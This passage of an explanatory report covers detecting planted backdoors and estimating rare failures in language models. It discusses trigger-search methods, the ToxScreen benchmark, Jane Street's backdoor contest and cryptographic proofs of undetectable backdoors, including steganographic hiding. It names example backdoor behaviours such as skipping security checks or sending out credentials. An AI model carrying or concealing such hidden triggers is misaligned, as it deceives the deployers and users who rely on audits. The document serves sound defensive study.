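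The method's weak point is that the estimate depends on how the company sorts the transcripts. If it counts every edited file as a separate kind of behaviour, nearly every transcript becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If it uses only three broad kinds, the estimate falls to almost zero. The company should write its sorting rules before it starts sorting and have a second person sort a sample.

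The estimate also has a wide margin of error in the worst case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any underlying distribution. With 5,000 transcripts, it limits the error to about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the company can be 95% confident only that the unseen share is below about 8%. The actual error is usually much smaller.

How many kinds remain unseen is harder to estimate than how often they will turn up. One formula, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), scales up the 300 known kinds by the estimated coverage:

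300 × 5,000 / (5,000 − 40) ≈ 302

This leaves two kinds to find, but the calculation in effect assumes that unseen kinds are as common as the known ones. Chao's estimator, which ecologists often use, also uses the number of kinds seen twice. If there are 20 of those, it gives 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 unseen kinds. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), which put one question to a language model 15 times, Chao's estimator overshot the number of new kinds that further answers would reveal, because it estimates how many kinds exist in all, however rare. The company would do better to report the 0.8% than any estimated total.

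### Two teams and the faults they share

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of faults from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two teams test the coding assistant separately. The first finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all faults, its 24 faults imply a total of

24 / 0.4 = 60

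Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so about 18 remain. With numbers this small, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so anywhere from none to more than 30 could remain.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. Red-teamers break both assumptions. *STAR* (2024) notes that they tend to favour familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, so repeated findings cluster there and blind spots remain elsewhere. The teams' findings then overlap too much, which makes the method underestimate the total number of faults.

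The same figures could also mean that many more faults remain unfound. Suppose ten of the shared faults were so obvious that any team would have found them. Among the harder faults, the first team found 20 and the second found 14, with two in common. The estimate is then 20 × 14 / 2 = 140 hard faults, or 150 faults in all, which leaves 108 unfound instead of 18. The company should estimate easy and hard faults separately, and choose teams with different backgrounds and tools. Two automated auditors built on the same model would probably share too many findings.

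The set of faults also has to stay the same between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a security team reviews code and leaves the faults it finds unfixed to see whether the quality testers find the same ones. The estimate has little value if programmers add new faults in the meantime. For an AI system, this means freezing the whole configuration until both teams have finished.

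*Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions planting faults to measure how many the testers find. The company could give a test copy of the assistant instructions to skip certain checks. If the testers find seven of ten planted faults, they may have found about 70% of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to find. The auditing games showed that testers' success depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted.

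### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Early work on rare failures used very small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often models of one to four layers would produce a particular token on random inputs. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. To find the true values for comparison, the researchers ran more than four billion random samples through each model for each type of input. The best methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that are more likely to produce the rare event and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

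In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) moved to commercial models and whole behaviours. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, meaning how often it produces the bad behaviour if the model answers it many times. A prompt can pass a single test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. As a service receives more prompts, it will probably receive some riskier than any in the test set.

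The team found a regular pattern in these worst prompts. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n,

log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − d × log n

where c and d are constants. The method estimates them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extends the line to larger n. In other words, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

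Suppose the company tests only 1,000 prompts on the coding assistant. The worst prompt in 100 makes it fail once in 10,000 answers, and the worst in 1,000 makes it fail once in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000, so its failure rate should be about 0.6%. For the worst in 100,000, −log Q should be about 1.7, a failure rate of about 2%.

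Jones and colleagues mostly tested whether Claude models would give information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of the misuse cases when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, because some misses were much larger. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

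These results come from favourable conditions. The test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts came from the same generator, but real users may change what they ask. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute if the model's token probabilities are available. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the team predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases. The largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in prompts, still far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive.

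Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from that copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as a thousandth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the company couldn't use it on its second model.

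They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. A forecast based on one wording of each request could therefore be far too low. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the test set and the simulated deployment, so the unseen prompts weren't very different from the tested ones.

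In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event from a model's answers alone, by splitting the event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of prompts like those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. As few as 200 tests were enough for an estimate on the 12 models they tried, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they studied only runaway length and repetition, which a program can score on a scale, and their prompts were artificial strings of tokens. They warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

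Whether a method tends to overestimate or underestimate also matters. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused Wu and Hilton's small models and found that importance sampling often reported zero for the rarest events, while another earlier method tended to overestimate them. Their new method was usually more accurate when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method's overestimates became an advantage.

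### Where a hidden trigger falls in these estimates

Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the coding assistant's model, and its trigger is the name of a customer the company doesn't have yet. The company tests 10,000 requests from last month's logs, and all of them pass. The 0.03% bound is correct for last month's requests. It doesn't apply to requests that contain the trigger, which could make up a fifth of all requests on the day the customer signs a contract.

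Good-Turing estimates fail for a related reason. Böhme's working hypothesis is that the rare kinds already found carry information about the kinds still missing. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, which range from common to very rare. The behaviour behind the trigger is outside that range, because its probability is zero in every transcript without the name and may be close to one in every transcript with it. The same 40 kinds would therefore have been seen once if the backdoor didn't exist.

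In capture-recapture, each team has almost no chance of finding the backdoor, so it affects neither the two totals nor the overlap, and the estimate of 18 remaining faults does not include it. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities need prompts that occasionally produce the bad behaviour, but a well-made backdoor may never activate without its exact trigger, even in 10,000 answers to the same prompt. Testers have to look for the trigger itself to find the backdoor.

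## Searching for a hidden trigger

To search for a trigger, testers add candidate triggers to prompts and watch for one that changes what the model does. If the trigger is a short string of text, they could in principle try every string. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens there are 30,000ᵏ strings of length k, and at 1,000 queries a second a complete search would take this long:

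| Tokens in the trigger | Possible strings | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 900 million | About 10 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | About 850 years |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | About 26 million years |

Even these figures are optimistic. Many current models have larger vocabularies, and with 130,000 tokens the search for a three-token trigger would take about 70,000 years. One query per string may not be enough, because some triggers work only on certain requests or only at one place in the prompt. A trigger can also be a topic or a writing style, which no single string defines.

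### What shortens the search

Knowing what harm to look for helps most. If the coding company suspects that a backdoor makes the assistant leave out input checks, a program can examine each answer for that fault. Without such a suspicion, someone has to judge whether each of millions of answers is odd.

Testing a list of likely triggers also helps, but it can find the trigger only if it is on the list. The company could list 2,000 current and possible customers, 200 countries, the next 1,000 dates and 500 software libraries. Trying each of these 3,700 candidates on 150 coding tasks requires 555,000 answers, which takes about 15 hours at ten answers a second.

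Finally, some backdoors also activate on strings that nearly match the trigger. Suppose one random string in a million is close enough. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, three million random strings have a 95% chance of including at least one that works. At 1,000 queries a second, testing them all takes 50 minutes instead of centuries.

### Search methods and the access they need

| Method | How the tester gets candidates | Access needed |
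|---|---|---|
| Plausible conditions | By thinking of names, topics, dates and styles | A chat API |
| Single-token scan | By going through the vocabulary | A chat API with a large quota, or the weights |
| Asking the model | By having the model describe its own behaviour | A chat API, or the weights for some versions |
| Gradient search | By calculating which change of token would help most | The weights |
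| Curvature scan | By taking a list and ranking it with measurements of the model | The weights |

The coding company can try plausible conditions on every model it uses, including the second model behind the API. A single-token scan takes longer. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and 150 prompts per token, it requires nearly 20 million answers, which would take about three weeks at ten answers a second.

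Asking a model whether it has been tampered with takes very little effort, but the answers are unreliable. Some tampered models disclose the tampering if testers ask in the right way, while the AuditBench models were trained not to. Anthropic has worked on "introspection adapters", extra weights that help a model report what it has learned, which were trained on models with planted behaviours, including backdoors. Using an adapter requires access to the model's weights.

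Gradient search starts from a random string and a target answer, such as "Sure, here is". For each position in the string, the gradient estimates which replacement tokens would make the target answer more likely. The method tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. It tests tens of thousands of strings instead of trillions. However, it needs a partly correct string to make the target answer slightly more likely than a completely wrong one does. If two correct tokens out of three have no effect, the gradient doesn't help find the third.

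### Early detection contests

Researchers first compared such methods in public contests. *Competition Report* (2024) describes one that used five versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, each with 7 billion weights. The organisers trained each version to be a harmless chatbot unless the request contained a secret string. They poisoned 25% of the training data to make these backdoors strong. Teams received 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples, and the organisers kept another 2,300 private for the final ranking.

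A deployer would have a harder task than the contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, who knew that every model had a backdoor and that it made the model harmful. The challenge also covered only attackers who want harmful behaviour.

### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested searches under conditions closer to a deployer's. The tester has the model's weights and knows what harm to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

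The team trained roughly 800 backdoored versions of six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the version, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a hostile tone or speak badly of one person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, and youth slang. For each set-up, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

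Not all of the backdoors worked. The best refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 82%, but the best one in Qwen3-4B raised it only from 13% to 22%, so it matters little if a search misses a backdoor that weak.

The simplest search did surprisingly well. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harm occurred. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups and in the top three in 17.

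This success was partly due to the team including the actual trigger in its list of candidates. That hardly matters for a single token such as "pls", because a tester could try every token in the vocabulary. But a trigger phrase of several tokens would be found only if the tester had already thought of it. The team also placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a deployer wouldn't know.

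Even when the trigger was on the list, other strings sometimes made it hard to identify. Training had made several models so easy to jailbreak that many random tokens could do it. In one test of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced compliance with 53% of harmful requests. When Qwen3-4B was used to classify messages, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful ones as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger. In a refusal test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. A more skilful attacker might leave fewer such side effects, which would make a single-token trigger easier to identify.

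Triggers based on a topic fired more widely than intended. One version of Llama-3.1-8B had a backdoor triggered by phrases about Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. A tester could therefore discover that the trigger involved American politicians without trying Biden's name.

Gradient search never found a planted trigger, only general jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. This is probably because the search aims to make the model begin with "Sure, here is", which many strings can do, so the gradient won't necessarily lead to the planted one. The workshop abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none can reliably bring out their backdoors.

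### Telling triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

Hughes and colleagues had more success with curvature, which measures how a gradient itself changes. They begin with a number B for how strongly the model's refusal mechanism is active on a prompt. B depends on both the weights θ and the prompt x, so they calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a change in the prompt alters B's sensitivity to the weights. They call the strength of the largest such effect σ₁. When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger leads the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The score for a candidate c is

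ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ is 10 without the candidate and 2 with it, the ratio ρ is 0.2. Most jailbreaks lowered the ratio much less, even when they produced the same harmful answer. The team kept only candidates that produced the harm at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method description but 0.80 in its results, so the filter should be tested on models that weren't used to set it.

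In a forum post on an earlier version of the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a curvature scan recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two kinds of gradient search. The comparison favours the scan because it ranks strings from a list, while gradient search has to build a string from nothing. Even with the scan, a tester who had the weights and knew the aim would have missed more than half of the triggers.

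The benchmark results also showed signs of tampering that don't depend on the trigger. Most standard test scores stayed close to those of the clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that deployers watch for such shifts. To detect one, a deployer would need a clean version of the model to compare against, and under the benchmark's rules there isn't one. Unusually high susceptibility to jailbreaks is easier to notice, because the deployer can compare the model with others of its size.

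These backdoors were fairly crude. The team expects the most dangerous real triggers to depend on what a model understands about its situation rather than on a few tokens, and a token scan could not find such triggers.

### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. A fourth model, with about 7 billion weights, served as a warm-up. Entrants knew that each model had a backdoor but, unlike the testers in *ToxScreen*, did not know what it did.

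zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that entrants had the complete weights and an API that returned both answers and internal activity. Few could use all of this. saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* estimates each large model at around 600 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. The API had a daily quota and sometimes took minutes to answer a batch of prompts.

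Another entrant, tushard, relays Jane Street's post-contest account in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Of the about 100 people who entered, about 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street said the trigger was broader than intended and often fired on any mention of pi. The first large model's trigger was a grid of full stops and capital Os. The model treated the grid as a position in the Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours, and computed the next position. Jane Street did not disclose the other two models' triggers.

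There are only 2⁹ = 512 such three-by-three grids, so anyone who had guessed the form of the trigger could have tried them all in about half a second at 1,000 queries a second. But a scan that added the right grid to ordinary requests might still have missed the backdoor, because the model answered normally when saladino93 put the words "Solve this:" before a grid that worked.

In March, Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have found triggers for all three large models and the warm-up, after six weeks of work and more than 5,000 recorded tests. With his triggers, each large model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. This looked like a common sign of success. In May, when Jane Street announced the winners, Kruger added a correction: "I was wrong, on all three." The models had been taking on the roles he gave them,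 as heavily trained chat models often do.

Kruger's warm-up answer also shows the danger of asking a model about itself. He fed the model tokens that had produced unusual internal activity, and it output "The Dormant One" as its trigger. The phrase fitted the contest's theme but had nothing to do with pi.

The entrants who made progress compared each altered model with its original. For the warm-up, several of them exaggerated the alteration. If W_base is the original set of weights and W_altered the tampered one, they ran the model with

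W(α) = W_base + α × (W_altered − W_base)

An α of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the tampered one. When α was about 5, the warm-up model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. At 10, it wrote mostly gibberish.

Once zxsimon and a friend knew the output, gradient search quickly found strings that produced it. These contained words such as "pi" and "digit", even though the search started from random tokens. This result is compatible with the 0% in *ToxScreen*, because an ordinary jailbreak can produce "Sure, here is", but hardly anything except the backdoor makes a model recite the golden ratio in words. Gradient search seems to work much better when the hidden behaviour is specific and the tester knows what it is.

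Running the large models with exaggerated changes would have been expensive, so on the last day of the contest saladino93 instead listed the tokens that lined up best with the changes to the first model's weights. Tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out in three early layers. He gave the list to Google's Gemini, which helped him arrive at the Game of Life. Kruger had seen similar tokens but discarded them as noise because "October" looked more like a trigger.

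The contest gives mixed evidence about whether access to a model's weights helps in finding a trigger. The weights helped several people with the warm-up and the first large model, but about 100 entrants who had the weights of the other two failed to solve them. Many had little money or computing power, and a well-funded laboratory might have done better. A deployer with only an API would have had less information than any of them.

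### Does the tester have to know the aim?

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. They call a backdoor "good" if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. They offer two arguments.

One argument against searching for a hidden trigger is that models have many conditional behaviours that users want. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a request, the model answers in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor, so a search for any phrase that switches the model's behaviour would produce many false alarms. The other argument is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

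The warm-up model is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. Entrants didn't know its aim, yet they found the golden ratio by exaggerating the changes to the weights. The backdoor had left a trace in the weights but no obvious one in ordinary answers. This method required the original model, which Hughes and colleagues assume the tester doesn't have. Deployers often do have it, since many models on public repositories are altered copies of well-known ones. Jane Street's entrants worked out which original had been used without being told.

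Other researchers have also tried to find triggers without knowing the attacker's aim. Microsoft designed its scanner to work without assumptions about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that ranks prompts grouped by topic. It ranked the trigger's group well above chance in all eight backdoored models tested.

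The claim is more convincing for a tester who has only inputs and outputs. They can compare the behaviour of two models but can't exaggerate the changes to the weights or look at internal activity. Without an aim, they have to investigate each strange answer separately, as Jane Street's entrants discovered.

But a deployer usually has some idea of the attacker's aim. The coding company can list perhaps ten things that an attacker would want from its assistant, such as stealing credentials, leaving out security checks or running destructive commands. Testing for all ten takes at most ten times as much work as testing for one, and less if the same answers can be used to check for several. The list will not cover everything. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* made models hostile towards Elon Musk whenever he came up in conversation, and Hughes and colleagues say that a tester who didn't already suspect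 the target would miss it. Even if the list included hostility towards a person, the tester would still have to guess which person.

### What counts as finding a trigger

Some false finds are very persuasive. In the Jane Street contest, tushard asked the first large model to write a function that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, the function hashed the password (converted it into a scrambled form) before looking it up. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026, the function compared plain passwords instead, which is much less secure.

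The year's effect on the model's code looked like the year-triggered backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. It survived repeated runs, and it disappeared when tushardahiya removed a colon or moved the sentence containing the year into the user's message. In an earlier write-up, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya was confident of having found a real family of triggers. But "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect as the year, and the official trigger was the Game of Life. The model was probably so close to evenly split between secure and insecure code that small changes in wording could change its choice.

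zxsimon ran stronger checks on the large models and still ended up with the wrong answer for the first one. After exaggerating the weight changes, he and his friend settled on a different repeated word as the hidden output of each model. Gradient search then found strings that produced the first model's word, "ODE". The search failed when they tried to produce another model's word instead, and it found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3. These checks showed that the strings exploited something particular to each altered model. They didn't show that this was the planted backdoor, because training that plants one behaviour can change others by accident.

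Jane Street's list of common false positives includes jailbreaks, German text from the third model, and the reply to "hello claude". The models responded to that greeting by identifying themselves as Anthropic's Claude, but the organisers said this was well known in DeepSeek models and unrelated to the backdoors. Entrants could have ruled out a backdoor here by trying the same greeting on the original DeepSeek-V3.

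Chance can also produce false finds when a search tries enough strings. Suppose a clean model complies with 10% of harmful requests whatever string accompanies them. If a tester tries 24,000 strings on 150 prompts each, the highest-scoring string will appear to raise compliance to about 21%. The tester should therefore retest the best candidates on fresh prompts and, as in an open-ended search, run the whole search on a clean control model too.

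A search can also find a string that triggers the backdoor behaviour but isn't the one the attacker chose. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a search on backdoored models mostly found garbled text with little or no relation in meaning to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, these strings succeeded almost as often as the real triggers, with an average difference of less than 5%, and sometimes more often. Finding such a string shows that the model can be made to misbehave, but it is evidence of a backdoor only if the string fails on a clean model, since garbled text can jailbreak clean models too.

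Even an exact, repeatable trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. It may be one of the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe, like the grass in the cow pictures. For example, a coding model might have learned from old tutorials to skip input checks whenever a request mentions an outdated library. The library's name would then pass every test that a planted trigger passes. It would reliably change the code, similar names would have no effect, and a model trained on other data wouldn't show the effect.

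Testing with prompts can't show whether someone intended the behaviour, but the company doesn't always need to know. If a phrase makes the assistant send out credentials, the company should stop using that model whatever the cause. If naming a library in the prompt makes the assistant write worse code, the company can work around the fault while it investigates the model's origin. Accusing the supplier of planting a backdoor requires evidence of who trained or altered the model and what they did to it.

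## Why clean outputs cannot rule out a planted backdoor

A company may have compared versions, searched for odd behaviour, tested the installed configuration and tried thousands of likely triggers, and found nothing wrong. Its model could still contain a backdoor. There is an argument that no further testing of inputs and outputs could settle the question. It has three premises:

1. The tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out.
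2. A backdoored model behaves like a clean one on every input that the tester can feasibly find.
3. Somebody can build such a model.

If all three are true, the tester gets the same answers from either model and has to reach the same verdict on both. For a language model, "the same answers" means the same probability for each possible answer. Better statistics can't tell the models apart, because they don't differ in anything the tester measures.

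The argument applies only to clean results, since a tester who happens to set off a backdoor has seen the model misbehave. The second premise depends on the word "feasibly", because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible input. In practice, testers may be unable to find a trigger because it is too rare to come up by chance or too hard to work out.

### A trigger too rare to meet by chance

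Write ε for the probability that a test prompt contains the trigger, and m for the number of test prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test prompt in ten million. The coding company could then expect the following, if it collects ten answers a second:

| Test prompts | Chance of meeting the trigger | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
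| 100,000 | 1% | 3 hours |
| 1 million | 10% | 28 hours |
| 10 million | 63% | 12 days |
| 30 million | 95% | 5 weeks |
| 46 million | 99% | 7½ weeks |

These figures are for one configuration, and they assume that the company's checker recognises the bad answer when it appears.

A trigger that is rare in tests can be common in real use, like the name of a new customer. If it were just as rare in use, it would come up about once in five and a half years at 5,000 requests a day, and the company could probably accept the risk. But an attacker who can get text in front of the assistant, for instance in a web page that it reads, can supply the trigger at will.

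### How far off a risk estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this gap between tests and use into a lower bound on the tester's error. Besides ε and m, the bound uses these symbols:

- δ is the probability that a request in real use contains the trigger.
- ℓ₀ is the average harm from a request without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- ℓ₁ is the average harm from a request with the trigger, on the same scale.
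- L is the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm per request in real use, which is

R = δ × ℓ₁ + (1 − δ) × ℓ₀

for a backdoored model and simply ℓ₀ for a safe one. In fixed testing, the tester draws m prompts at random from one source and doesn't react to the answers. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses to estimate R, its average error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

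(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

In the proof, the two models answer differently only if a prompt contains the trigger, and with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ no prompt does. The tester's record is then the same for both models, although their true risks differ by δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between those risks is off by at least δL/2. The tester cannot tell which model produced the record, so if both are equally likely, the estimate will be on the wrong side half the time and the average error will be at least δL/4.

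Suppose the assistant always fails when the trigger is present and never fails otherwise, so L is 1, and a fifth of real requests will contain the trigger, so δ is 0.2. If ε is one in ten million, the bound after 100,000 prompts is about 5 percentage points. The tester's worst-case error is larger than this bound. Reporting a risk of 0% would be 20 points too low if the model has the backdoor, and reporting 10% would be wrong by 10 points whether or not it has one. More testing hardly helps at first, as the bound is still above 4 points after 1.6 million prompts.

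For adaptive testing, Srivastava gives the attacker a trigger set chosen at random, so that every prompt has the same probability ε of being in it, however cleverly the tester used earlier answers to pick it. The chance of hitting the set within m prompts is at most m × ε, and the error on the worst model is at least

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This bound has ε where the first one had δ, which makes it far weaker. With the numbers above, it comes to about one in 40 million. A trigger set chosen at random turns up as rarely in real use as in tests, so it does little damage on average. A large gap between tests and real use requires someone who sends triggers on purpose and knows how to make them when the tester doesn't. Srivastava proves that this is possible too, but only under an assumption from cryptography and if the tester can't run the model's internal trigger check separately.

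The paper is a preprint by one author, and a later proof in it still contains abandoned steps, but the two bounds above rest on simple arguments that a reader can check. They describe the worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that typical trained models behave this way. The bounds also assume that the model shows no sign of the hidden behaviour unless the trigger is present. They apply even without an attacker. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow, sold to a driver who lives where it snows all winter.

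### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, a tester has almost no chance of finding a trigger, even by searching cleverly instead of trying inputs at random. In their example, a bank pays another firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

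"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let A be any test that ends by either flagging a model or passing it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible time,

|P(A flags an honestly trained model) − P(A flags a backdoored model)| ≤ negl(n)

The security parameter n sets the length of the secret key. A feasible time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test that flags 3% of honest models therefore also flags 3% of backdoored ones, with a negligible difference. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every black-box test, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for every white-box test.

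According to the black-box theorem, every training procedure can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but if they don't, most of the encryption and digital signatures in use today are insecure. Trusting a black-box test to rule out every backdoor would therefore mean accepting that most of today's encryption and signatures are insecure.

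The theorem holds because finding a trigger without the key would be as hard as forging a digital signature, the code that lets a computer confirm who published a software update. The difficulty depends on the key's length. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take around 10²⁸ years. Unlike Srivastava's second bound, this result does not limit how often the attacker uses the trigger.

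Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. A bank that caught one doctored application could block it but would be no closer to recognising the next. They also prove that a backdoor can survive further training, because any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A deployer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model on its own data will remove a backdoor.

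### When the tester also has the weights

The black-box theorem doesn't extend to a tester who can read the model. Such a tester still couldn't find a trigger, but might well notice from the network's structure that it has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result on white-box undetectability is much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This backdoor is replicable, though, so anyone who sees one triggered input can activate the backdoor on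 any other input. Nobody builds language models this way, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training procedure, as long as the supplier obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. The result assumes a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can feasibly tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

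Language models need an extra step because an attacker cannot change text by tiny amounts, as they can the numbers the loan model accepts. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking text, and show in outline how a suitable method of hiding messages, if one exists, would make an undetectable backdoor possible.

| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Main assumption | Do examples help others make triggers? |
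|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Any | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Two kinds of one-layer network | Everything, including training data | Certain mathematical problems are hard | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, once obfuscated | The full obfuscated model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |

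Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Publishers of open-weight models don't obfuscate them in this way, and a deployer who received an obfuscated model could at least see that it was obfuscated. The proofs are therefore a serious obstacle for the coding company with the second model, which is behind the API, and a much smaller one with the model it downloaded.

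### Backdoors that attackers can train

The proofs show that somebody could build an undetectable backdoor. Most published experiments use backdoors that come from poisoned training examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that these backdoors can't meet the same standard of undetectability.

Kaneko argues that if an attacker can plant a rule by poisoning, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it. The attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and labels each with the answer the model should give. If the attack succeeds, the model reacts to new triggers that were not among the examples, so it must have learned the attacker's rule in training. The defender can use the same training procedure to learn that rule.

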